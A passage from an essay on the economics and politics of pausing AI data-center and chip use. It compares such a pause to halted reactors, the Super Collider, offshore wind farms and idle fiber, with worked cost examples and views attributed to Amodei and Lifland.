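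The power plants and lines that serve the data centers do have captive customers, and some lawmakers want to protect those customers in advance. New York's package would make the largest developers contribute to grid upgrades. Hawley has cosponsored a bill that would require data centers to have their own power source. Both measures would make developers bear more of the loss from a later halt.

### A pause that can end

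Most of the projects in these precedents were halted permanently. Nobody expected the Super Collider, for example, to restart once water was filling its tunnel. A pause, however, lets owners wait, which is valuable if they know roughly how long the pause will last.

Suppose the owner of the $30 billion of chips has to switch them all off but can sell them abroad immediately for $21 billion. The chips will be worth $24 billion after one idle year and $18 billion after two. At 8 percent interest, the owner should keep them if the pause will end within about 14 months and sell them if it will last longer. An owner who cannot predict how long the pause will last may sell too early or wait too long.

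Short halts can be extended. The Energy Department has now issued seven 90-day emergency orders for the Campbell coal plant. Amodei's proposal would let an agency lengthen the 60-to-90-day wait substantially, and Anthropic has said it will extend its own training delay if it is not satisfied by January. There may be good safety reasons for this flexibility, but it makes the cost of a halt harder for lenders to estimate.

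The stop-work orders against offshore wind farms are a better guide to a pause on AI compute than the cancelled reactors. The wind farm halts lasted only weeks, but they cost developers millions of dollars a day, and some developers nearly lost their installation vessels. A data center under construction could lose its electricians, its place in the queue for transformers or its delivery date for chips, so a six-week stop might delay its opening by several months. A waiting period for models would not cause this delay, because construction workers could stay on site.

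### Were the halted projects already failing?

Lists of halted projects have a selection bias, because governments and owners are more likely to stop a project that is going badly. The WPPSS reactors, V.C. Summer, the Super Collider and the American supersonic airliner were all in serious trouble before anyone stopped them. Projects that went well, or had enough support to survive bad news, are missing from these lists.

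AI in 2026 looks different in at least some ways, since Nvidia's customers are using the chips they buy. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* reports that Nvidia had record quarterly revenue of $81.6 billion, $75.2 billion of it from data centers. It also cites a Goldman Sachs model in which annual AI investment grows from about $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031. High spending does not prove that demand will last, as the fiber companies discovered.

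Strong demand changes what a halt costs. Take two projects on which the owners have each spent $1 billion and need another $200 million to finish:

| | Failing reactor | Popular data center |
|---|---|---|
| Value when finished | $550 million | $1,800 million |
| Minus the cost to finish | $350 million | $1,600 million |
| Value if stopped now | $400 million | $800 million |
| Effect of stopping | Gain of $50 million | Loss of $800 million |

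The reactor's owners lost a great deal of money before the halt, and stopping is the right decision. The data center's owners lose $800 million because of the halt itself, even though their site is worth twice as much as the reactor's. A study of failed reactors would therefore underestimate how much a halt costs the owners of a successful project and how hard they would fight it.

Four of the precedents involved assets that were working or close to it, so they are more comparable to a data center in high demand than the others are. Shoreham's owner gave up a finished plant only after the state agreed that customers would pay for most of it. The owners of Germany's reactors received about 13 percent of what they had reportedly claimed, and China's miners apparently received nothing. The developers of the American wind farms won court orders and resumed work. The owners' legal rights and political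 influence seem to have mattered more than how much they had invested.

Some AI projects would fail even without a moratorium, however. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* concludes that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some areas, and lists speculative data centers among the weak ones. The 47 large projects that fell through in 2026 probably included many of these. A moratorium would stop good and bad projects together, and some developers would blame it for losses they would have suffered anyway. Anyone calculating compensation would have to exclude those losses, as the German court excluded the extra years of production that parliament had only just granted.

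### Would idle AI sites find new uses?

Two precedents suggest that halted data centers could be reused. Later Internet companies cheaply put idle fiber into service, and AI companies wanted cryptocurrency-mining sites for their power connections. A data center has land, a substation, cooling and usually a fast fiber connection. Ordinary cloud computing needs all of these, and a factory could use the land and the power. If a pause stops only training, the chips can still run existing models for customers.

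The comparison with fiber is weaker for the chips, because they lose value quickly while idle. Suppose an AI site cost $10 billion, with $6 billion for chips, $3 billion for the building and $1 billion for land and power, and it sits idle for three years. If the chips last five years and the building twenty, the chips lose $3.6 billion, the building $450 million and the land and power connection perhaps nothing. Almost nine-tenths of the loss is on the chips, so a new owner would get a building with a good power supply and a lot of old equipment.

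New users may also be hard to find during a general halt. Bitcoin miners could sell their sites to AI companies because AI was growing as mining weakened. No other industry in 2026 is looking for power on a similar scale, so if AI companies had to stop using their sites, many would come up for sale with few buyers. Sites near cities would do best, while a remote campus built around its own gas plant could stay empty for years.

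A new use would probably come quickly for chips under a training limit, and more slowly for power connections under a wider shutdown. Owners could not count on one for chips that nobody could legally run for several years.

### Does so much investment make a pause impossible?

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Many people would add that too much money is now involved. Hyperscalers have up to $4 trillion at stake, pension funds own their shares, and their suppliers employ people in many states. The Super Collider's supporters were too few and too concentrated to save it, but that is less likely to be true of AI's supporters.

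Maine shows how little investment it can take to block a moratorium. A single $550 million project, not yet built but supported by a small town, was enough to defeat one that nearly every Democratic legislator had backed. The project mattered because it promised jobs in a poor area, so the obstacle to the moratorium was future income rather than money already spent.

But New York imposed its moratorium when far larger projects were waiting to connect. Fourteen state legislatures have considered restrictions, and calls for a national moratorium come from both parties. Hashim and colleagues report that a poll published by Transformer found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. None of this shows that Congress would pass a strict law. A moratorium on new permits is also much easier to impose than an order to switch off existing chips.

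Existing investment can create support for some kinds of pause. A company with many finished data centers might welcome a moratorium that keeps its rivals from building more. Developers with unfinished sites would object, but lawmakers could exempt projects already under way, as Mills wanted for Jay. Each exemption would reduce opposition to the pause but also weaken it.

Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible mainly because he worries about authoritarian states, but also because he thinks the benefits of AI are too great to give up. Sunk costs have little to do with his reasoning. Lifland, by contrast, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. They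 disagree about whether China would agree to slow down and how long it would take to make AI safe, and the history of cancelled power plants can't settle either question.
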